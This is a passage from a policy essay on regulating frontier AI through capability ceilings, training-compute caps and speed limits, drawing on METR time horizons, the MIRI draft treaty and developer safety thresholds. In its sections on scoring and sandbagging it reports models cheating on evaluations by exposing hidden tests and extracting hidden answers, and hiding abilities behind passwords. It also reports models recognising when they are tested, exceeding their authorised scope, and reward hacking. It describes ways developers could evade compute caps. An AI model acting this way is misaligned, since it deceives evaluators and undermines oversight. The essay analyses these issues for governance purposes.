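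When the test suite changes, a regulator also has to decide whether "16 hours" still represents the same level of capability as when the law passed. Even within one suite, time horizons are an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

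It is also unclear how well the hours measure AI's ability to do real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. By that measure the 50% horizon is under four hours, not a week. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from similar data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do, because tests favour tasks that a computer can mark. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

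These objections are good reasons not to use the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers. They matter less for a ceiling, which only requires a number that rises with the danger. A 16-hour limit could work even if no model that reaches it can do 16 hours of anyone's job. But lawmakers would have to know that when choosing the number, or they would set it far too low or far too high for the danger they want to prevent.

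### The set-up and the scoring

A model takes a test through a harness, the software that passes it the questions, gives it tools and manages its memory. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the standard harness deletes the model's reasoning after every move, while the other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, lets the model keep it. Whether the model exceeded a ceiling of 80% would therefore depend on which harness the tester used.

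Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers object to the higher score because rival developers can't use that harness. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to rank companies fairly, but 99.9% is the more relevant figure for a ceiling, because a model is as dangerous as its best available set-up makes it. The law should count the highest score anyone can get from the model, which means paying testers to try hard to reach it.

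Testers also have to decide how to score attempts in which a model cheats. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it tested before release in June, cheated more often than any public model it had run on the same harness. In one case the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

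METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is right for measuring how well a model does honest work. GPT-5.6 Sol falls below a 16-hour ceiling because of this rule. But a legislator who worries about AI escaping human control has reason to prefer the figure that counts cheating as success, because a model that gets at its examiner's hidden files has shown some of the ability that the ceiling is supposed to limit.

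### When the model does not try

All of these measurements assume that the model does its best. That assumption fails when the developer or the model deliberately lowers the model's scores, which is called sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless tests. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities from anyone who did not give a password. A company that faced a ceiling would have a motive to sandbag, and so might a model that preferred to stay in use.

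A model can only hold back selectively if it can tell a test from ordinary work, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models of that time could do this well above chance, though not quite as well as people. This ability also casts doubt on reassuring results. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model that faces a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and Astra 0%. The score alone does not show whether Astra is much better behaved or better at recognising this kind of test.

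The AI Futures Project proposes further training on the tested tasks. This is probably the best remedy, because a model that is hiding a skill should need only a few examples before the skill shows up, while a model that lacks the skill has to learn it from scratch. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because enough extra training creates the ability the testers are looking for.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, about sandbagging and reward hacking, which means chasing a high score in ways nobody intended. He also finds the model very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which is a problem if an AI grader decides whether the model is legal.

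### Too early and too late

A test result shows what a model can do with the tools available at the time. Later tools can push the model over a score ceiling, as they could under the early wording of the Sanders–Casar ban. If Astra had been released with only the standard harness, it would have stayed under an 80% ceiling until somebody wrote software that let it keep its reasoning.

This happens all the time on a smaller scale. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompting, tool use and light extra training. Most raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run. A regulator can order a company to test again every few months and to withdraw a model that exceeds the ceiling. But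 the company cannot withdraw a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Test results also come too late, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model's time horizon once the model exists, and the company can use it in the meantime. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Staff were already using the strongest of them for research when METR's report disclosed the models on 5 November. A ceiling that applied at release would not have restricted any of the three.

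### What companies did at their own lines

AI companies have set capability thresholds for themselves for several years, usually for one danger at a time. This avoids the weakness of a general index, since a model's skill at writing poetry, for example, doesn't affect whether it crosses a threshold for cyberattacks.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open up new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. Business Standard describes the Critical level in cybersecurity as the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and build working exploits against well-defended systems largely without help. During testing, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's browser.

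Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, OpenAI's highest danger level, and that it had paused internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. Two days later it began releasing the model but limited the most dangerous functions to a small group of vetted users. The Critical rating therefore led to more safeguards and a restricted release, but not to a stop.

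Later that month OpenAI did shelve a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is a problem with what the model tends to do, so a capability ceiling would not have caught it.

Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI R&D. The higher weapons threshold, CB-2, covers help with novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that the model had not crossed CB-2. As with disempowerment, the company cannot run a full test, so it has to infer the answer from partial tests and expert opinion. It is also judging its own product.

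The AI R&D threshold is closer to a numerical limit. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic did not believe its models had reached it. METR then spent 11 weeks inside the company and estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it included unreleased models. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

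Anthropic's threshold is 2 and the estimate is 1.9, not all of which comes from AI, so the company could reasonably argue that it is still below the threshold. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the same report and Anthropic's policy and thinks the company has already crossed it. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Even if both sides agreed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, the company plans to respond by making its models harder to steal and monitoring its AI development closely, not by stopping.

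Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains these thresholds, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The prisoner's dilemma probably explains the change, but it also means that a company will keep to its own line only as long as it is willing to accept the competitive disadvantage. This is the main argument for putting the line in a law that binds all companies.

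### Making the number safer

The simplest remedy is a safety margin. If lawmakers fear models that reach 16 hours, the law can require the whole interval to lie below that level and put the burden of proof on the developer. A model with an interval as wide as Mythos Preview's could then score at most about 6 hours. With the even wider interval of Opus 4.6, the limit would be about 3 hours, roughly Lee's estimate for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. The real margin would be somewhat smaller, because METR has more tasks at these shorter lengths and can measure more precisely there. Still, a ceiling that appears to be above the frontier would in practice ban most of the frontier models of 2026. Better tests would narrow the margin, which gives companies a good reason to pay for them.

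Companies already apply a rough safety margin, stated in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without proof that it had reached that level. A law could do the same by treating a threshold as crossed whenever the developer cannot rule out that the model has crossed it.

Keeping tests private makes it harder to train a model to pass them. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40% when METR left them out, although Anthropic denied training on them and METR thinks the high scores on those tasks were genuine. Secrecy does not stop a company from training on similar tasks, or from avoiding them if it wants a low score. Secrecy is also hard to maintain in a criminal case, because a defendant who faces 20 years in prison over a test result will demand to see the test.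 Once lawyers and expert witnesses have examined it, the regulator needs a new one.

Testing during training is the best way to deal with late test results. Developers already save copies of a model as it trains. Testers could run cheap benchmarks on each copy, convert the scores into a rough time horizon as Ho and colleagues do, and start METR's slower evaluation only when a copy gets close to the ceiling. Training would pause until the result came in. METR estimates that its roughly 1,000 test runs could in theory finish in about a day, and that repairs and checks for cheating take up much of the remaining evaluation time, so the pause could probably be shortened.

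Tests on an unfinished copy will usually understate what the finished model can do, because much of a model's skill at coding and using tools comes from the training that follows pretraining. Training therefore has to stop below the ceiling, by a margin that somebody has to guess from earlier models. If the margin is too small, the company will already have the forbidden model on its servers by the next test.

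## Caps on training compute

The main reason to cap training compute instead of capability is that developers know how much compute a run will use before it starts. If the law forbids runs above 10^25 FLOP, the company, the regulator and a rival government can all tell in advance whether a planned run is legal. A model over the limit is never trained, so nobody has to test it or stop it from copying itself.

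*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2024) adds two more reasons. Total training compute has been a good guide to the capability of general-purpose AI, and large amounts of it are scarce. ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of those chips.

The link between compute and capability comes from scaling laws. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from this one:

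L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, which equals the logarithm of the perplexity that OpenAI wants to publish. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the error that remains however large the model and its dataset are. A developer can reduce the rest by raising N or D, either of which takes more compute. But the formula predicts how well a model guesses text and doesn't directly predict whether it can break into a bank. Aguirre accepts this weakness in a later version of his proposal, Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, where he calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

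### Counting the FLOP

In these symbols, the earlier rule of thumb for training compute, C, is

C ≈ 6ND

To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is

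6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times too much. A law that relied on the formula would have to specify which parameters count. Under a cap of 10^24, DeepSeek could have trained the same model on at most about 4.5 trillion tokens.

The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which grows when the texts are long. It also leaves out failed runs, small experiments and the generation of training data. It underestimates the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes. The model has to write answers before it can learn from them, which takes another 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. If it writes eight answers and learns from one, the total is 22 FLOP per parameter for each token it learns from, not 6.

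A cap also has to specify the precision of the operations it counts, because chips can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Otherwise, a company can lower its FLOP count by using fewer but more precise operations, or more but less precise ones, depending on the rule.

### Proposals from 10^23 to 10^27

Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, first proposed a hard limit in 2023. He pointed out that GPT-4 took roughly 10^25 FLOP to train and could match typical people on many intellectual tasks, so that amount of compute might mark the boundary between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. He also wanted to limit how fast a model runs, because people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that works much faster than they do. He estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to handle text at human speed.

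That early version left the limits open. The 2025 version in Keep the Future Human proposes starting limits of 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running it, and would require reports to a regulator above 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP per second. No system had reached the training limit at the time. The speed limit is at least 10,000 times what Aguirre thought a model needed to keep up with a person, and equals about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running one system at full capacity. It might restrain a superintelligence, but it no longer does much to keep humans in the loop.

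Aguirre intends these caps as a backstop against runaway superintelligence and doesn't expect them to prevent AGI. He would govern less extreme systems through licensing and strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. In his plan, the US government would first ask companies to stop runs above the limit, then require chip makers to report large computations, and then negotiate a treaty with China and other countries.

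Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, want to stop much earlier. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The 2026 conference version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, keeps these thresholds.

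Scher and colleagues start the prohibition slightly below the training compute of models that were near the frontier when they wrote. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a cap set too high could be disastrous. Some arms treaties have also set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required its signatories to scrap dozens of large warships.

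Sixteen H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed it by accident. Any larger run would need written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors, and the developer could use only training methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

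Models that already exist need a separate rule, because 50 to 100 of them had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 and anyone can download the weights of many of these. The draft treaty lets people keep using them but prohibits further training above 10^23 FLOP. This limit is quite strict and would have prohibited DeepSeek from training V3 further to make R1. The difference between the compute estimates for the two models suggests that this training, which was mostly reinforcement learning, took very roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

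Other treaty proposals allow a single international project to use more training compute than anyone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one by Bilge, in which only a joint laboratory may train models above 10^23 FLOP, and even that laboratory may not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would allow only a multinational consortium to train models above 10^24 FLOP.

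Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers to regulate, but don't cap it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but it can continue training and can contest the presumption. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework.

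| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft treaty, existing models | 10^23 of further training | Prohibition |
| MIRI draft treaty, new models | 10^24 | Prohibition |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Only a joint laboratory may train |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | Prohibition |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24 | Only a multinational consortium may train |
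| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Safety duties |
| Sanders–Casar House bill | 10^25 | Temporary pause, then approval |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency duties |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 | Prohibition |

The prohibition thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, mostly because their supporters want to prevent different things. Aguirre wants to rule out the most extreme systems, while the MIRI researchers want to stop development before AI can automate AI research.

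The 10^25 threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill is reasonable for a short pause. It covers GPT-4 and anything that takes more compute, and it does not affect universities or small companies. But GPT-4 is obsolete, and the threshold would have missed DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which each took at most half that much compute. If the pause lasted, the bill's annual adjustment could correct this, provided that the head of the new department lowered the threshold rather than raised it.

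### How better methods erode the cap

Algorithmic progress makes every FLOP worth more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* represents this by treating a newer model as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has:

N_eff = N × e^(at) and D_eff = D × e^(bt)

Here t is the time in years, and a and b measure how fast methods improve. Multiplying the two gives an effective compute of C × e^((a+b)t). If r stands for e^(a+b), the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year. A capped run therefore catches up with a larger run of size F, done with the methods available when the treaty was signed, after

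t = ln(F / cap) / ln r

Suppose the cap is 10^24 and F is 2 × 10^25, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The larger run uses 20 times as much compute, so if r is 3, the capped run catches up after ln 20 / ln 3, or about 2.7 years. The table shows other cases.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to match 2 × 10^25 | Time to match 10^26 | Time to match 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
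| 6-fold | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16-fold | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60-fold | 0.7 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of the estimates near the top of the table. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Gundlach and colleagues got about 3-fold, and Amodei guessed about 4-fold in 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a plausible range of several-fold to tenfold or more, and the 6-fold row is a middle value in that range. Relaxing some of the statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

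The last two rows use the range of 16-fold to 60-fold from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which MIRI published about a month after the draft treaty. If the upper figure is right, the treaty's cap would allow the equivalent of a 2 × 10^25 FLOP run within nine months.

The 3-fold and 60-fold estimates measure slightly different things. The 3-fold estimate covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. MIRI looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and included the training that follows pretraining, which has improved a great deal. It also fitted its trend to the most compute-efficient models at each date, so its estimate reflects the best developers rather than the typical one.

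Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an older study of image recognition, which found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system. Progress looks smaller with an easier target, because old methods could reach it with only a little more compute than new ones. If the target is hard enough, old methods might never reach it, and the measured saving has no upper limit.

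The 60-fold figure is probably too high for a world with a cap. In a LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter calls it an overestimate, though he finds 16-fold to 26-fold at some capability levels reasonable or only slightly high. Newer developers may have trained for the benchmarks, or the test questions may have leaked into the training data. Reasoning models score better partly because they use more compute when they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference. Some small models do well because they learned from the output of bigger ones, and that source of progress should gradually run out if a treaty stops people from building bigger models.

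Most of the estimates above describe earlier years, and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic could push the rate up. If negotiators plan for 3-fold progress a year and it turns out to be 16-fold, the margin will be gone in 13 months instead of 33, so it seems wise to plan for a rate well above 3-fold.

The MIRI cap may already need revising. If training methods have improved 3-fold since November 2025, a 10^24 FLOP run at the end of 2026 is equivalent to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the older methods, nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. If they have improved 6-fold, it is equivalent to more than gpt-oss-120B used. MIRI chose the cap because it was below the near-frontier models of 2025, but it would now allow a developer to match them.

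It is also unclear how far better software could erode a compute cap. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could increase effective compute about a trillion-fold, and that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP, which is also the MIRI cap. The comparison is rough, since evolution had shaped the brain before this learning began, and Aguirre's figures put thirty years of brain activity closer to 10^25 FLOP. Still, it suggests that the laws of physics allow a 10^24 FLOP training run to produce an AI as intelligent as a person.

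### Ways around a training cap

If the law counts only pretraining, developers can easily get around a cap by using reinforcement learning. The MIRI draft closes most of this loophole by counting any process that adjusts a model's parameters. But its limits apply to each training run, and its definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on the same model add up. A developer could train an existing model a hundred times, using 9 × 10^21 FLOP each time. Each run would stay below the monitoring threshold, but together they would use nine times as much compute as the treaty allows for a single run of further training. Negotiators could fix this by adding one sentence to the treaty.

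Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer has a large model generate answers and trains a small model to imitate them. The small model's training run may be well under the cap, even though the model benefits from the compute that went into the large one. People can already download many large models, so a treaty would leave developers with plenty to distill from.

A model can also improve without more training by reasoning for longer before it answers, and a cap on training compute doesn't prevent this. Aguirre's proposal partly addresses the problem by counting the computation behind each answer as well as the training, but his limits still allow a lot of reasoning. A system running at his maximum speed of 10^20 FLOP per second could work on a single answer for almost four months before reaching his cap of 10^27 FLOP.

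The MIRI draft leaves inference mostly unrestricted because it was not obvious that the AI systems of August 2025 could do much to advance superintelligence just by running. The METR finding at Anthropic makes this position hard to defend. If existing models already speed up AI research, a cap that stops new training runs but lets those models work on better algorithms will erode faster.

Better tools have a similar effect. Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. If software around a capped model provides that benefit, the 20-fold gap in the example shrinks to 4-fold, and at 3-fold yearly progress the model reaches the old level after 1.3 years instead of 2.7. A developer can also connect many models, each under the cap. Aguirre concedes that enough carefully made networks, connected in the right way, might amount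 to a superhuman AI, though he expects such a system to be easier to manage than a single giant network if it is designed so that people can read what its parts send each other.

### Lowering the cap, restricting research and counting everything

Regulators could respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the cap as methods improve. (A cap that rises each year is a speed limit, which serves a different purpose.) To hold capability roughly constant, they would have to divide the cap by r every year. A cap of 10^24 would fall to 10^22 after 4.2 years at 3-fold progress, or 2.6 years at 6-fold progress. A run of that size takes 16 H100s about a week. Aguirre gives the speed of a top gaming card of the time as 330 trillion FLOP per second, so one such card could in theory do the run in about a year. Regulators could inspect a few hundred data centers, but they could not feasibly inspect everyone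 who owns a gaming computer, and most people would rightly object if they tried.

Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree, and a country that had just found a more efficient method would have a reason to refuse.

This is why the MIRI researchers also want to restrict research. Scher and colleagues argue that AI could otherwise keep getting more capable under a fixed limit on training. The draft would restrict research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper to train, as well as work on methods for training across scattered computers and on better AI chips. The technical body would either ban a line of research or allow it under supervision. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would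 remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

A research ban is far more intrusive than a compute cap, and the authors say they are not excited about it. They argue it is feasible because few people do this work. They count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and think a few hundred of them are critical, so governments could interview them, track where they work and reward whistleblowers. But a useful idea can fit in a short document, and about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. American law has a precedent for restricting ideas, since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb.

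The ban might also have to cover more than algorithms. *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may really come from better data. If so, a regulator could stop every new training algorithm and the cap would still weaken as companies hired experts to write better examples. The MIRI draft includes data selection and data generation among the methods it regulates, but it is hard to tell a company that is writing a good textbook from one that is writing training data.

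Counting all stages of training is the easiest of the three repairs to adopt. SB 53 already includes later fine-tuning in its total. Aguirre goes further and counts the compute used for everything that went into a model: data preparation, pretraining, later training and, for a distilled model, the training of its teacher. He excludes the compute behind material that a person has since significantly changed. If a model trains on a chatbot's draft that someone has significantly revised, the chatbot's FLOP don't count toward that model's total.

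This closes the distillation loophole in principle, but it can give odd results. A small model that learned from two teachers of 6 × 10^26 FLOP each would exceed the 10^27 cap, even if both teachers were legal and more capable. A developer who learns from a rival's model over the internet may also not know how much compute the rival used.

Aguirre's count also excludes trial models that a person decides to discard. That makes sense for estimating the compute that went into the final model, but it lets a company train a thousand trial models, learn from them which method works best, and then use that method in one legal training run. To limit such experiments, a rule would have to cover all the compute the company uses for research.

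## Limits on how fast capability may grow

A speed limit lets AI keep improving but caps the rate. The cap can apply to an input, usually the compute used for the largest training run, or to scores on capability tests. Dario Amodei instead uses "speed limit" for his proposed waiting period, as Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*.

A speed limit suits people who think that society and safety researchers could cope with powerful AI if they had longer to adjust at each stage. Because it only delays further growth, it would not satisfy anyone who thinks that AI must never reach a certain level.

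### A limit on the growth of training runs

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post written soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, proposes that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year from 2020 to 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the largest run could grow by a factor of 1.58 each year. It could double every 18 months and grow a hundredfold every decade.

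The proposal was modeled on the 2°C climate target, a single number that people can support for different reasons and through different policies. The post therefore deliberately offers no policy or justification. One commenter pointed out that the comparison is inexact, because the 2°C target is a ceiling and doesn't allow a fixed rise in temperature every decade.

The limit follows this formula:

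log10(F) = 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)

F is the largest permitted training run in FLOP, and Y is the date in years. The 24 stands for 10^24 FLOP, roughly the largest run at the start of 2022. The post sets the starting date in the past because, if the count began on the day of the agreement, anyone who wanted a laxer limit could delay signing and train bigger models in the meantime.

The post estimates that GPT-4 took 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which has a logarithm of 25.447. Solving for Y gives 2022 + 1.447/0.2 = 2029.24, or 29 March 2029, six years after OpenAI released the model. This date is quite sensitive to the compute estimate and to how often the limit rises. With Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 would have become legal in mid-2028. If the limit rose only once a year, on 1 January, GPT-4 would not have been legal until 2030, because the limit for 2029 is 2.51 × 10^25 FLOP.

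The limit would reach 10^25 FLOP in 2027, 10^26 in 2032 and Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 in 2037. The post estimated that training runs were actually growing about 3.2-fold a year (0.5 orders of magnitude), while Epoch AI's 2024 estimate was four- to fivefold. At fivefold growth, developers would use up a year's permitted growth in three and a half months.

A commenter objected that any such limit should be slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A slower limit would build up an overhang, which somebody could suddenly use to train a far better model than anyone else has. The 0.2 target meets this condition, since doubling every two years is only 41% growth a year.

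But better chips explain only part of the growth in training runs. If chips improve 1.41-fold a year and runs grow fivefold, the remaining factor of about 3.5 comes from buying more chips and using them for longer. If a company kept buying chips at that pace, its largest legal run would use a smaller share of them every year. So a lot of unused capacity would probably build up under the target, even though the target is faster than Moore's law. Another commenter replied that stopping people from exploiting this capacity may still be easier than learning to control advanced AI in a very short time.

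Better training methods are a bigger problem. The post tries to deal with them by limiting an "effective training footprint" instead of raw FLOP. The footprint includes the compute used for any earlier model the developer started from and for every model in a combined system. If a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given result by some factor, the regulator multiplies the footprint by the same factor.

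Ho and colleagues estimate that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. If the footprint counted all of this progress, a target of 1.58-fold growth a year would require the largest legal run to shrink by almost three quarters a year in raw FLOP, since 1.58/6 is about 0.26. If it counted none, effective compute could grow 9.5-fold a year, compared with 30-fold if raw compute grew fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, the slower rate is about two thirds of the faster one. The same target can therefore mean anything from a mild slowdown to a drastic cut, depending on which innovations the regulator considers "major".

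### How much slower compute would slow AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how far slower growth in compute would delay METR's time horizon. They start from

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better algorithms. They assume that A improves when companies spend more compute on experiments, E, though new ideas may get harder to find. METR's time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at a roughly constant exponential rate up to 2025. Given that, the model implies

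growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + k × growth of E)

Here γ measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and k measures how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. Growth means the growth of the logarithm. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth of the time horizon.

The researchers tested one part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Models within each family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so a plot of log time horizon against log compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families. A single slope fitted well, with an R² of 0.906, or 0.949 after they corrected for Meta training its small and large models on the same text. They estimated this slope, γ, at about 0.45, so with the same methods, ten times the training compute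 makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

This is fairly thin evidence for a law of AI progress. It comes from only two model families. The researchers inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattens somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and his co-authors don't consider the test decisive either.

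They then used OpenAI's own forecast of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that forecast, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend had continued. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow years. If the flattening is real, the delays would be longer still, with a one-week horizon at 50% reliability coming seven years late instead of two.

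The same equation gives a rough estimate of the 0.2 target's effect. Suppose all of a company's R&D compute has been growing fivefold a year. If the target applied to all of it, the time horizon would grow only 29% as fast, doubling about every two years instead of every seven months. But the target restricts only training runs. If compute for experiments kept growing fivefold a year, and k is 0.95, the paper's rough value for OpenAI, the time horizon would grow 63% as fast and double about every 11 months.

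All these figures assume that compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. If the model includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers could change the result much more, because companies can copy them. The model assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. METR's finding that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes this assumption harder to accept. If it is wrong, a compute slowdown would delay AI progress less than the paper projects.

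The projected dates already look too late. Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of about 16 hours in spring 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 3.4 more doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that would take about 15 months, so a one-month horizon would arrive in 2027.

### A limit on measured capability

A limit on how fast test scores may rise can be set without working out how much each FLOP adds to capability. If a company improves its model with better data or algorithms instead of more compute, the score still rises and the limit applies. The limit also holds back more progress when research speeds up. If AI researchers tripled the unrestricted rate of progress, the permitted rate would stay the same.

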